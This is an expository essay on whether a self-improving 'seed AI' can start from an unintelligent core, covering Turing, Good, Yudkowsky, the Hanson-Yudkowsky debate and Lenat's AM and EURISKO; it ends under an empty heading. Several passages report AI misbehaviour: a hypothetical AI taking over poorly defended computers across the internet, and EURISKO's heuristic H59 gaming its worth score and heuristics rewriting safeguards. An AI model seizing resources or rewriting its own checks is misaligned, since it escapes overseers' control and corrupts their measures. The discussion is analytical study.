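# Whether a seed AI can start from an unintelligent core, and what would show that a level of general intelligence is achievable

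## What is a seed AI, and what would it mean to start from an unintelligent core?

A seed AI is a computer program designed to understand, modify and repeatedly improve itself. People would write the early versions, and the program would later take over, with each version designing a more intelligent one. Writers on the subject disagree about how intelligent the program must be for this process to begin. Some suppose that a program with almost no intelligence could start it, while others think people must first build a mind that can make sense of its own design.

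### From the child machine to the seed AI

The idea of a seed AI is older than the term. Turing (1950) asked how anyone could program a machine to succeed at the imitation game, his test in which a machine tries to pass for a human in typed conversation. He guessed that the machine would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his rate every day for fifty years would write roughly a billion digits, if they discarded nothing. He thought a faster method was desirable.

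Turing's faster method was to program the mind of a child and then educate it. He held that an adult mind comes from its state at birth, its education and its other experience, and he hoped that the state at birth was the small part. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He thought teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child. Hall (2007) calculated in *Self-improving AI* that part of one adult's time for twenty years is less than 1% of the labour of sixty programmers working for fifty years.

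That saving depends on the notebook being nearly empty, which Turing only hoped was true. He also considered a child machine with a complete system of logical inference built in, whose store would be largely full of definitions and propositions before the first lesson. Hall called the notebook picture quite optimistic. He wrote that after half a century of programming adult abilities directly, the field was close to having a mind with everything except the ability to learn and grow.

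Turing expected people, rather than the child machine itself, to make the changes to its design. They would try one program, see how well it learned, change it and try again. He likened this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change that will fix it.

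He did wonder about a mind that could keep itself going. In an atomic pile below a certain size, a stray neutron causes a disturbance that dies away; in a larger pile the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Most human minds, Turing suggested, are like the small pile, and answer an idea with less than one new idea on average. A few answer with a whole theory. Could a machine be made to do that? He had no argument that it could, and said so. (John von Neumann supposed a similar critical size for machines that build other machines.)

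The best-known version of the self-sustaining process comes from the statistician Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argues, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

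Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, presents this argument as an echo of Turing's proposal, which obscures a large difference between them. Turing's machine starts as a child, while Good's starts above every adult. Good can infer that an "ultraintelligent" machine would be "better at designing machines" only because he defines it as having superhuman skill at everything, so his argument gives no reason to expect an explosion from a program that starts out unintelligent. He thought that people would have to understand more about the human brain or human thought to build the first ultraintelligent machine, and that they would most likely build it out of vast artificial neural circuitry.

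Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999), later a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, said in the mailing-list message *Re: AI* that he had invented the term "seed AI". He defined a seed AI as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture. It would redesign itself to be more intelligent, use the new intelligence to do so again, and continue until it reached the limits of its hardware or became clever enough to develop nanotechnology. The correspondent he was answering had likened seed AI to the evolution of life, but evolution involves no understanding, which Yudkowsky's definition requires.

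The looser picture has survived anyway. An entry on seed AI at LessWrong, a discussion site with many posts about AI, says the program would likely begin with "a minimal intelligence" and evolve over many iterations to the human level or past it. Yudkowsky disagreed, arguing that self-improvement becomes useful only when there is already some intelligence to do the improving. The entry is also inconsistent. It says that earlier learning methods never achieved an understanding of their own programming, but it describes a program with hardly any intelligence as doing so.

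### Cores, bootstrapping, and two kinds of self-improvement

The core of a seed AI is what the program can do when self-improvement begins. Bootstrapping means gaining ability mainly through one's own earlier gains rather than through outside designers. For example, when someone learning French switches from a bilingual phrasebook to a dictionary written entirely in French, her core is the vocabulary she already has. If she knows two thousand words, she can bootstrap, because she can read many of the definitions and each new word helps her read others. If she knows none, she can't learn from the dictionary, however long she spends with it. It is disputed whether a mind similarly needs some initial intelligence to bootstrap.

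Self-improvement is weak when a fixed process improves the material it works on. A gardener who saves seed from her best tomato plants each autumn will have better tomatoes after ten years, but she will still choose them the same way. Self-improvement is strong when the improvements also make the process itself better. A machinist can use a lathe to cut a more accurate screw for that same lathe, which then cuts everything more accurately, including its next screw.

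Yudkowsky (2002), in the message *Re: Seed AI milestones*, drew the distinction to argue that the roughly exponential growth of human knowledge sets no minimum speed for a seed AI's early progress and no maximum for its later progress. The growth of knowledge is weak self-improvement, because knowledge made further knowledge easier to gain while the brains doing the work stayed the same. Those brains were powerful from the start, whereas a seed AI would improve itself but begin as a much poorer improver.

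The line between weak and strong self-improvement is less sharp than the terms suggest. A student who discovers a better way to study will learn everything afterwards more quickly, including other study methods, so her process of improving has arguably improved too. Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher to whom Yudkowsky was replying, had described the human brain in a similar way: its low-level learning rules are fixed, but its high-level ways of learning are themselves learned. Yudkowsky counted this as weak self-improvement. Turing had asked how a learning machine's rules can change if they must describe completely how it will react, whatever happens to it. He answered that the rules that change are of a more modest kind, and he pointed to the Constitution of the United States, presumably because ordinary laws can change while it stays in place. By that reasoning, even the most thorough self-improver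 has some fixed rules. Anyone who reports strong self-improvement should therefore say which process got better, and at what. Yampolskiy offers a practical test of this kind, under which a system that engineers a faster type of memory meets the definition, but one that buys more memory has only grown.

### The vocabulary of present-day systems

Much of the recent evidence comes from language models. A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple units with adjustable connections. It learns from text to predict what comes next, and can then write prose or program code. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers build such systems in stages. In pre-training, they expose the network to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which has broad information but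 no further training on particular tasks.

Developers then refine the base model, often by reinforcement learning, rewarding the outputs they want and penalising those they don't. For mathematics and program code, the reward can depend on whether the answer is correct. Turing tried rewards and punishments on a simple child machine and noticed that, if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the pupil receives no more information than the number of rewards and punishments. He concluded that the machine would need another channel for most of what it had to learn. In a modern language model, pre-training on human writing fills much of that need.

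Training a language model is weak self-improvement at most, because a fixed algorithm adjusts the model's connections. A scaffold is ordinary program code that calls a language model repeatedly and directs its work, for instance by keeping a plan, running the programs the model writes and passing back the results. If a model rewrote its own scaffold, and the new scaffold made it better at rewriting scaffolds, that would be a modest case of strong self-improvement.

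### Three meanings of "unintelligent core"

People who argue over whether a seed AI can start from an unintelligent core often have different programs in mind.

One kind of unintelligent core is a program with very little designed content and a great deal of search. Turing's notebook comes close to this, and he favoured a random element in the search because a very large number of behaviours would probably satisfy the teacher. In the extreme case, the program is little more than an instruction to try everything. Yampolskiy describes one such method, Levin search, which considers every possible string of source code up to some length and selects one that it can prove to be an improvement. In theory it will find a better program if there is one, but no computer could finish the search, because each extra binary digit doubles the number of strings, and there are more strings of 300 digits than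 atoms in the observable universe. A core like this could in principle succeed without being intelligent at the start. Whether it does depends on how much searching the builder can do, how reliably the test picks out real improvements, and how much information comes in from a teacher, a body of data or an environment.

A second possibility is a program that changes its own code without understanding it. Some computer viruses rewrite themselves to escape detection, but this does not make them better at anything. An optimizing compiler translates human-written code into machine instructions and makes the result run faster. Since a compiler is itself a program, its makers can speed it up by running it on its own source code. Yampolskiy gives illustrative figures of perhaps a 20% gain on the first pass, 3% on the second, and none after a few more. The gains stop because the compiler, though faster,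 still has the same optimization methods and has already applied them all.

Yudkowsky's own plans included blind rewriting. In *Milestones for GISAI*, Yudkowsky (2001) set out three stages for a seed AI, the first of which combines "the reach for general intelligence" with "unintelligent self-modification". In that stage, programmers would build the parts of a mind and make them work together, beginning with a single thought scripted step by step in advance, while simple rules for improving other rules ran in the background. This blind process would assist the programmers, not replace them. Self-modification would draw on general intelligence only in the second stage.

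The phrase can also refer to a mind that is general but feeble, one that knows a little about many things, including its own design, but reasons about them badly. A young child is the familiar model. If this is what the LessWrong entry means by minimal intelligence, its account is much closer to Yudkowsky's definition, because a feeble mind has some understanding to work with. But that understanding may not be good enough for the mind's changes to itself to help. Yampolskiy contrasts brute-force search with systems that use scientific competence to engineer and test their own replacements. He says the fundamental open problem of the field is whether a system of any capability can deliberately invent a more capable one.

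Conclusions about one of these cores do not carry over to the others. The compiler stops improving because its list of optimizations is short and fixed, so its failure doesn't show that a long, open-ended search would also stall. Biological evolution produced human beings without understanding anything, so search without understanding can produce intelligence given enough resources, but this doesn't show that a program making blind changes to its own code would get anywhere on a laboratory's budget. If a language model improves its own scaffold, that is evidence about a system already full of human knowledge, and almost no evidence about a core that starts with none.

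Language models are easy to misplace in this scheme because their position depends on whether one considers them before or after training. Before training, the system is a fairly short program, a network with random connections and a very long search for better ones, so it belongs with Turing's notebook. After pre-training, it is much nearer to a general mind of some strength. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone who reports that an AI "started from nothing" may be referring to either stage.

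### Why the starting point matters to anyone with a design

The first question is whether a seed AI can start from an unintelligent core, in any of the three senses. The second is what would show that a given recipe reaches a given level of general intelligence. A recipe is a way of making an AI, specified by its design, training method, data and computing power. A level is how generally and how well a system performs across many kinds of task, compared with humans or on some stated scale. The answer to the first question determines how much work the second requires.

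Suppose a team proposes to build a mind of roughly human ability, and a sceptic asks why their design should get that far. If almost any core can bootstrap itself, the team can reply that the program will improve itself the rest of the way. They would still have to show that the process starts and keeps going, but they could leave most of the hard problems of intelligence to the machine. If self-improvement needs a capable core, the team must first produce one through design, training, data and computing power. They need separate grounds for expecting the program to reach the level at which its own changes begin to help, because the gains that might follow are not evidence that it will get there.

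Even if a core must be intelligent, the sceptic has not shown that nobody can build an intelligent one. Similarly, the French learner needs two thousand words, but she may still be able to learn them from a teacher.

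## Why did Yudkowsky say that self-improvement is no shortcut to intelligence?

Yudkowsky meant to build a seed AI himself, yet he expected self-improvement to contribute little early on. In February 2002 he guessed that 80% of the effort would go into general intelligence, 10% into making that intelligence improve itself, and 10% into making it friendly to people.

He gave his reasons that year in a long paper on how people might build a general mind. Most of the paper describes the general intelligence that he thought had to come first, and only the last part deals with seed AI. There he calls recursive self-improvement, in which each gain can help the program find the next, "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to achieve AI".

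### A weak mind understands little of itself

Yudkowsky started from the difference between evolution and design. Evolution changes genes at random, tests the whole organism and keeps what survives. It very rarely produces two changes that help together but do harm separately, whereas human engineers plan such changes all the time. He reasoned that anyone who is building an intelligence anyway should want intelligence to do the improving.

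Yudkowsky argued that self-improvement requires intelligence, and a seed AI has hardly any at the start. Until its parts work together, the programmers have only the separate abilities of those parts to use. When the parts first do work together, the resulting mind will be feeble, and so bad at understanding complicated systems, including its own program. It may be able to understand small pieces of itself if the programmers explain what each piece is for and supply a simple measure of success. Yudkowsky thought the same difficulty applied to any complicated system, so an AI not intelligent enough to understand a large payroll system would not understand itself either.

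Suppose the programmers ask such a program to speed up the routine that fetches its memories. It times some alternatives and finds one that is twice as fast. The program now runs a little faster, but it is no better at judging whether it should store memories in that form at all. That would require understanding how memory serves the rest of the mind, and the programmers still have to do that part of the thinking.

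Once the AI has rewritten a component, it can improve its own work in a second round if it has become more intelligent. But if it has rewritten only a few small components, the second round brings only small gains, which may not lead to a third. Meanwhile, the programmers are improving everything else, so Yudkowsky concluded that they would account for almost all of the early progress.

Yudkowsky thought a weak AI could still be useful. Programs don't get bored, so they can do tedious work that people skip. A skilled person may optimize a short stretch of code better than a compiler does, but the compiler can put far more effort into a whole program than anyone would. Yudkowsky also hoped to give an AI a kind of sense organ for code. He compared a human programmer to a painter with no visual cortex, who has to work one pixel at a time. An AI that could perceive code directly might program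 better than people while being less intelligent in other ways. On his account, the core therefore needs intelligence, but not human-level intelligence in everything.

### The epochs and the ladder

Yudkowsky divided a seed AI's development into epochs. He used separate scales for how well the AI understands code, what its self-improvement achieves, and how much of the work it does, because an AI could be further along on one than on another.

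| Epoch | Understanding of code | Results of self-improvement | Share of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Speeds up code without changing the method, like a compiler | Applies a fixed set of routines until they find nothing more | No more help than an ordinary compiler |
| Second | Swaps one method for another with the same simple purpose | Finds some extra gains, at exponentially rising cost | Improves a handful of components; the total is small |
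| Third | Links methods to simple measures of usefulness, so it can invent and test new ones | Always has many minor improvements in view, but only programmers open up new kinds | Does a significant part of the work; programmers supply nearly all the creativity |
| Fourth | Understands how its parts produce intelligence, and can add a new process that contributes | Sometimes becomes intelligent enough to see new kinds of improvement | Makes the same kinds of improvement as the programmers, who are better at it or have more time |

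In the second epoch, each further improvement takes more computing power than the last. If the amount doubles each time, the tenth improvement after the first takes about a thousand times as much as the first, and the twentieth about a million times. According to Yudkowsky, an AI without significant intelligence would stay permanently in the first epoch of understanding, as nothing more than an optimizing compiler.

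The programmers are still ahead of the AI in the last row. Yudkowsky noted that he had left out the obvious next epochs, in which the AI catches up with the programmers and then overtakes them. He had also left out open-ended self-improvement, the point beyond which progress would continue without programmers. Whether an AI can pass that point depends on what he called the ladder question, which is whether climbing one rung reveals enough new improvements to reach the next. The size of a single improvement doesn't determine this. He compared it to a line of dominoes, where one falling domino may knock over two more or the entire line, depending on how they stand.

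### A toy model of the ladder

A toy model, which is not Yudkowsky's own, quantifies the ladder question. Suppose each unit of improvement makes r further units possible. One unit from the programmers then leads to r units, those lead to r² units, and so on. The total is 1 + r + r² + r³ + …, which equals 1/(1 − r) when r is less than 1.

If r is 0.3, the first four rounds add 1, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.027 units, and the total never exceeds 1.43. The programmers supply the first unit, so the program itself adds less than half a unit. If r is 0.9, the total approaches 10, but it takes 22 rounds to reach 9. If r is 1, every round adds another unit and the total grows without limit. If r is above 1, each round adds more than the last. With r at 1.1, the total is about 16 after ten rounds and more than 1,100 after fifty. The model ignores hardware limits, which a real program would eventually reach.

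An AI can do most of the work of improving itself and still depend on its programmers. When r is 0.9, it contributes nine units of improvement for each one of theirs, but if they stop, its progress gradually stops too. Its share of the work is therefore poor evidence that it could continue alone.

The model's worst simplification is that r stays the same. A more capable program understands more of itself and should find more improvements, which raises r, but it has also used up the easiest ones, which lowers r. Suppose r is 0.3 below level 10 on some scale of ability and 1.2 above it, and the program starts at level 1. Each unit from the programmers raises it by 1.43 levels in total before it stalls. Six units bring it to about level 9.6, and the seventh takes it past 10, after which it keeps improving without help. Yudkowsky expected this situation, in which only an intelligent core can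 bootstrap.

Swapping the two values of r makes the same program climb from level 1 after a single push, then stall permanently at about level 12. In that case, an unintelligent core would be enough to start with, but it would not lead to anything very impressive. Whether a program climbs or stalls early on is therefore a poor guide to how it will do later.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, sets out a pessimistic case in which r would be tiny. For many problems in computer science, each equal step in performance takes several times as much computing as the last, so the return on work grows only as its logarithm. With base-ten logarithms, a million units of work return 6 units. If the AI reinvests those 6, its return rises by less than three millionths of a unit. He calls this an "intelligence fizzle".

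Yudkowsky also uses a nuclear pile to introduce the opposite possibility and to bring in speed, which the toy model leaves out. In the first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The growth was that slow only because 0.6% of the neutrons came out after a delay. If each neutron had led to 1.0006 new ones without counting the delayed ones, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. For an AI, the corresponding delay is the time between finding an improvement and using it. An AI can run new code at once, but it may have to wait for a factory to make a better chip.

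### Impossible, or only unreliable?

Yudkowsky's paper makes two claims about unintelligent cores. The weaker is that nobody can rely on exponential bootstrapping from one, and the stronger is that an AI without significant intelligence will never get past the level of a compiler. His argument supports the weaker claim much better, because it shows only that an unintelligent program gains little from understanding itself, and a program can also try changes blindly and keep the ones that test well.

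A thief who knows nothing about locks can still open a safe by trying every combination. If the safe has three dials of a hundred numbers each, there are a million combinations, and at one every five seconds he will need at most 58 days. With six dials, he may need up to about 158,000 years. He could still open the second safe eventually, but he would be unwise to plan on it. Nobody knows how many changes a simple program would have to get right, by blind trial, to become a general mind, or how many of those changes would give any sign of being right.

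Yudkowsky conceded that, in theory, general cognition might not be required, since evolution managed without it, although it took a very long time. He also said that people had no idea where the point of open-ended self-improvement lay. These admissions are hard to reconcile with the word "permanently". His stronger claim holds for a program that has only a compiler's fixed set of tricks, but not for every program that starts without intelligence.

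Yudkowsky also had a moral reason for preferring an intelligent core. He could see how a system that did not deliberate might bootstrap itself in theory, but he could not think of a way to place such a system "within the human moral frame of reference". Presumably, programmers could explain to a reasoning mind what they care about and why, while a blind search would keep whatever scored well. This is a reason not to build such a system, but it is not evidence that the system would fail to bootstrap itself. If anything, it makes the possibility of success more worrying.

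Yudkowsky also tried to show that some core must be good enough to start improving itself. If people can build an AI roughly equal to a human, he argued, it would be biological chauvinism to insist that this AI could never learn to improve its own code, because people would already have solved that problem. However, a whole research community would have solved it, and an AI equal to one person may not match a community.

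His 2013 report closes much of this gap with a stronger example. Yudkowsky imagines an AI equivalent of the mathematician John von Neumann that runs so fast, and does so much in parallel, that it explores computer science further than all previous AI designers. He argues that if this AI could not build something better than itself, people could not either. If an intelligence explosion is possible at all, this sets an upper limit on how intelligent its starting core would need to be.

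### Where he placed the starting point

The idea that a core either takes off or stalls is older than the 2002 paper. In September 1998 Yudkowsky told the economist Robin Hanson, on a mailing list, that a seed AI would develop in "a series of sharp snaps and bottlenecks". Each gain in intelligence would either bring enough efficiency to sustain further self-improvement or fail to. Progress would be slow only when people intervened or added computing power. He expected a long period of adding computers and fiddling with the code before the breakthrough. Asked for his grounds, he replied that he had designed the AI and thought it would work this way.

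The toy model suggests that Yudkowsky drew the contrast too sharply. A program with r at 0.9 multiplies its programmers' work tenfold but never takes off. He needed the further premise that r is unlikely to stay near 1 for long, which he argued for ten years later.

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects blog posts, mostly from late 2008, in which the two argued over whether an AI could improve itself to overwhelming power within weeks or even hours. In one of these posts, *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky compares spending the interest on a bond with reinvesting it. An owner who spends the interest receives the same sum every year. If she buys more bonds with it, her income grows in proportion to what she already has. The equation y = m × t becomes dy/dt = m × y, whose solution is exponential. After fifty years, a $100 bond at 10% has paid $500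 to an owner who spends the interest, while an owner who reinvests it has bonds worth about $11,700.

People already use knowledge to gain more knowledge, but this is only weak self-improvement. An AI could also use what it learned to rewrite the algorithms it thinks with, though Yudkowsky did not conclude that this must lead to rapid growth. A compiler that recompiles itself gets only one boost, and EURISKO, a program that revised its own rules of thumb, also stopped making progress. He expected a new AI to be a "baby" that would stall almost at once if it had to improve itself, so its makers would have to keep developing it until its own improvements were large enough to lead to others.

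Yudkowsky thought that once an AI could improve itself, its progress should either stall or explode. Steady growth would require returns to diminish at just the right rate, which he called an "extremely narrow soft-takeoff keyhole". His 1998 argument lacked this premise, but he supported it only with historical examples: evolution had improved brains without slowing down, and unchanged human brains had improved technology at an exponential rate or faster. He admitted that he did not think anyone could solve such equations for a real self-improving AI. Without knowing how r changes with ability, we can't rule out that it would stay close to 1 for a long time.

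More computing power could also carry an AI over the threshold. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky describes an AI on a thousand processors that needs fifty years to make the improvements it has already identified. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents many more. Each improvement now applies to far more computing power, so it may lead to enough further improvements to keep the process going. He said the AI must already be improving itself, however slowly, for this to work. A merely stupid AI would not qualify, because a poor algorithm gains little from extra hardware.

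By this time he was also taking less intelligent cores more seriously as a danger. *Permitted Possibilities and Locality* lists the ways he thought AI could develop. In the first, programmers with only partial insight build a mind that is less intelligent than they are but performs its cruder operations much faster. It passes the threshold, reaches the level of a very clever human, comes to understand intelligence and then becomes far more intelligent. Speed makes up for part of the missing understanding, much as evolution made up for having none by searching for a long time. He called this the major nightmare scenario for how a dangerous AI could originate.

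The 2013 report roughly plots this trade-off on two axes, the quality of an optimizer's thinking and the amount it searches. Human researchers think well but had tried relatively few designs in about sixty years, while the AI programs of the day thought badly and had not searched enough to make up for it. Neither had set off an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky says this leaves plenty of room for an AI more efficient than evolution but less intelligent than a computer scientist. It also leaves room for the view that only real competence in computer science is enough, because mice "would have a hard time doing better than chance at modifying mice".

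Yudkowsky's median guess was that a seed AI's starting level is well above an improved compiler or genetic algorithm (a program that imitates evolution) and significantly below the fast von Neumann. He said the guess rested mostly on ignorance. The range is so wide that it gives an AI developer very little to plan with, but it is consistent with his original view that a core needs more than a compiler's abilities.

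### Hanson's objection to small cores

Hanson doubted that even an intelligent core would improve itself much on its own. In the 1998 exchange, which Yudkowsky quotes, Hanson argued that people try the easy, valuable improvements first, and that this offsets the advantage of growing more intelligent. He also said that large improvements are rare and that growth comes mainly from many small ones spread across an economy. He asked why an isolated seed AI should find a very long run of easy gains in its own design when nothing similar had done so.

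Hanson's main historical case was Douglas Engelbart, who understood by 1962 that computers could help people build better tools for building tools. Engelbart's team showed the public a computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. The team had the right ideas years before almost anyone else, and it was trying to do what a seed AI would do, but with human minds to start from. Yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, and its tools had not made it radically better even at improving tools. Hanson did not think a few more key insights would have helped, because he thought most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users. Yudkowsky attributed the difference between Engelbart's team and a seed AI to the curve of self-optimization. In the terms of his distinction between weak and strong self-improvement,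 Engelbart's tools improved the team's work but did not change the brains that designed the next tools.

Hanson and Yudkowsky came to see that much of their dispute was about what a mind consists of. Hanson distinguished a system's architecture (its most important and least modular features) from its content (the many small parts that can be added one by one). If AIs improve mostly by gaining content that developers can share or sell, AI as a whole might advance very fast without any single project getting far ahead. Yudkowsky expected architecture to matter far more. He thought a well-designed mind could learn what it needed from a few programmers and a large store of data.

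Hanson gave an example of how much insight Yudkowsky's picture required. Twenty deep insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, but he thought an AI would need to grow by more than twenty factors of ten to take over the world. Yudkowsky rejected the second figure. He expected programmers to spend some years pushing the AI to a critical point, after which it would gain two to six factors of ten before it could develop nanotechnology. A million is six factors of ten, so by his estimate Hanson's twenty insights would be enough for that stage. But Hanson was measuring total capacity to do things, roughly like economic output, and he wanted evidence that even twenty such insights existed.

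They also disagreed about Cyc, a long-running project to give a computer common sense by entering facts one at a time. Hanson admired it. Yudkowsky thought nearly all of its knowledge was fake, and suggested replacing every English word in a program with a meaningless symbol to see what the program could still do. A chess program would play exactly as before, while Cyc would keep little beyond some simple mathematics. Hanson answered that a person whose every word became a random symbol couldn't hold a conversation either. That is a fair criticism of the test, but it doesn't show that Cyc understood its facts. Yudkowsky's best point was that chimpanzees, whose brains are much more sophisticated than Cyc, can't learn that Paris is the capital of France. A learner needs suitable machinery before it can use content, but the example doesn't establish how much content it also needs.

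Hanson's objection does not support starting from an unintelligent core. If he is right, a capable AI needs a lot of accumulated detail as well as a good design, and a small program would have to get that detail from somewhere. The objection is less relevant to whether the program could learn it from outside. In 2013 Yudkowsky noted that open-source chess programs had advanced faster because their makers could copy one another's improvements. He now thought it possible that many AIs would advance together, though he still expected one to pull ahead.

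In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) returned to the argument after the AI company DeepMind built a program that learned the board game Go without studying any human games and became superhuman after three days of playing against itself. He took this as evidence for the importance of architecture, because the program had done without centuries of accumulated human skill. He also admitted that he had lost money betting against the speed of DeepMind's progress in Go, which had not even required self-improvement in his sense. People designed the fixed procedure that trained the program, so the result supports the idea that a Go program can start with very little, but not that a core can redesign itself. Hanson replied that one system built around a simple tool is little evidence of how complex a broadly capable system must be. In a later post, *Foom Update*, Hanson accepted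 that architecture had a substantial influence on the newest AI systems, but noted that the best of them were not far ahead of the second and third best.

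## Why was open-ended self-improvement called a fallacy?

Long before Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about small cores, researchers had built programs that were meant to learn and improve themselves, but the programs had stalled. Some people concluded that it was a mistake to think any machine could keep improving itself without limit, and they called this mistake the bootstrap fallacy. Hall reported in 2007 that their view had a fairly strong following in AI and cognitive science.

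Critics who called open-ended self-improvement a fallacy most often cited AM and EURISKO, two programs by the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat. Hall found this ironic, because these programs had come closer than any others to the kind of learning researchers wanted.

### AM and the rediscovery of arithmetic

Lenat wrote AM for his doctorate at Stanford University, which he received in 1976. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) traces the idea to an earlier program of Lenat's, which had reproduced a classic piece of AI research perfectly but couldn't do anything else. He decided that a fixed target had made success too easy, so he gave AM no target and had it explore elementary mathematics for anything interesting.

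AM started with 115 simple concepts, mostly from set theory, such as union and equality. Lenat (1976) describes each concept as a kind of form with about 25 slots for its definition, examples, generalizations and so on. Most slots were blank, and AM worked only by choosing a blank slot and trying to fill it. Lenat gave AM no knowledge of numbers. He also gave it no knowledge of proof, so it could propose theorems but not prove them.

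A concept's definition in AM was a short program in Lisp, a programming language with close ties to mathematics. The program checked whether an object was an example of the concept. For "set of sets", it checked that the object was a set and that every member was also a set. AM could replace "set" with "list" throughout to get a test for lists of lists. It then treated the new test as the definition of a new concept and searched for examples.

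About 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb that usually help but can fail, guided these changes. One of Lenat's heuristics was to try a looser version of any concept that had very few examples, and another was to study the inverse of any interesting function. The heuristics added tasks to an agenda, a list ordered by priority, and attached reasons to each task. AM took the task with the best reasons, spent as much time on it as those reasons justified, and returned to the list.

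Lenat's *AM article for AI Handbook* (1979) traces AM's route to arithmetic. AM tested random pairs of objects for equality and found very few equal pairs, so a heuristic led it to look for a looser relation. One result was "has the same length as", which led to the counting numbers. AM got addition from the union of sets and reached multiplication in four different ways. Inverting multiplication gave it the divisors of a number. A rule about extreme cases then directed it to numbers with very few divisors, and in four seconds it found 24 numbers with exactly two. The person watching renamed these "Primes". AM then conjectured that every number has a unique factorization into primes, and that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture.

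Within a couple of hours, AM had defined about 300 new concepts, roughly half of them well known to mathematicians. Lenat wrote in his thesis that AM had found no mathematics new to mankind purely on its own. Its proposal to study numbers with unusually many divisors led to a new result, but with human help.

After AM's first 200 or so discoveries, according to Johnson, the share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10%, and AM defined concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even. It never mastered remainders or exponents and never came close to fractions. Lenat blamed the heuristics. He had written them for sets, and they became less useful as AM's concepts moved further from sets. When he added some new heuristics by hand, the share of good concepts rose only slightly.

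This was weak self-improvement because AM gained concepts while its way of finding them stayed the same. In the toy model of the ladder, r fell as AM climbed.

### EURISKO and the heuristics that changed heuristics

The obvious remedy was to let the program improve its heuristics too. In EURISKO, which Lenat began in 1976, each heuristic was a concept with its own slots, so a rule about generalizing concepts could also generalize rules. Lenat writes in *EURISKO* that he stored the program's control procedure in the same form, hoping the program would rewrite it. That would have been a very thorough form of strong self-improvement. But the program's changes to this procedure always caused bugs, which Lenat attributed to its poor grasp of programming and of learning. Yudkowsky later gave much the same reason for expecting a weak mind to be bad at redesigning itself.

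EURISKO had its most famous success at Traveller, a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. A ship had about 50 features with roughly ten options each, which makes 10⁵⁰ possible ships, and a fleet could include up to a hundred different designs. Lenat typed in 146 concepts from the game and a conventional fleet of twenty large ships. EURISKO altered the fleet, simulated battles between the versions, and looked for rules that explained why the winner won. Its first changes were random, but later it chose them using the rules it had found, such as that smaller ships were better.

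After about 10,000 simulated battles, EURISKO had a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and armed with many small weapons. Most human players brought about twenty ships with one enormous gun each. In a typical battle, EURISKO's side lost 50 ships and destroyed the entire enemy fleet. EURISKO won the American championship in 1981.

Lenat acknowledged that EURISKO had learned about the rule book rather than about naval warfare. For instance, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. EURISKO therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board, so the first hit still left enough people to run the ship. EURISKO's lack of common sense helped, because it had few preconceptions about what a warship should look like.

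The following year's tournament is better evidence of bootstrapping. The organizers changed the rules and published the final version only about a week beforehand. Lenat told Johnson that this would not have been enough time in the first year. But EURISKO now had general heuristics about the game, including one that recommended nearly extreme solutions over the most extreme ones, and it won again. What it had learned by designing fleets had therefore made it faster at designing them. This is a case of strong self-improvement, although it was confined to one game.

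Lenat also did much of the work. He read through the results every morning, deleted the rules he thought were wrong and rewarded the ones he liked. He credited 60% of the 1981 win to himself and 40% to EURISKO, and thought that neither could have won alone. The split is his own estimate, but it makes EURISKO a poor example of a program that improves without help. Lenat was judging which of its new ways of thinking were any good, which is the job a seed AI would most need to take over.

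EURISKO's results in other fields were mixed.

| Field | What EURISKO found | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | About 200 interesting concepts out of a thousand, including 11 valuable heuristics | No powerful heuristics specific to set theory or number theory |
| Lisp programming | Some ways to speed up its own code, and a small bug in the Lisp system | Most changes to its own code were useless or harmful |
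| Circuit design | A simple device that performs two logical operations at once | Only about one plausible design in 500 was interesting |
| Simulated evolution | Rules about which mutations go well together, which made the animals improve quickly | Lenat did not know whether real evolution works this way |

One of EURISKO's failures has become famous. EURISKO scored the worth of each concept, and a new heuristic called H59 quickly rose to 999 out of 1,000. Lenat couldn't see what was so good about it. He eventually discovered that whenever EURISKO made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers without having contributed anything, so the scoring system rewarded it for other heuristics' work.

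The fault was hard to repair because the heuristics could alter all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard Lenat added. He finally put a small part of the program where the heuristics couldn't change it. A self-improving program needs some test of improvement, and if it can rewrite the test, it may raise its score without getting any better. Lenat's solution was a fixed rule of the kind Turing had expected in any learning machine, but EURISKO could never improve that part of itself.

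Both programs were also limited in what they could learn. Lenat (1983), in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, points out that a discovery program has to run experiments, and that in most fields it can do so only in a simulation. A program given a simulator based on Newton's physics may rediscover Newton's laws, but it will never discover Einstein's, because nothing in the simulation obeys them. Such a program can't learn facts about the world that its simulator leaves out, however well it rewrites itself.

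### Why small changes stopped working

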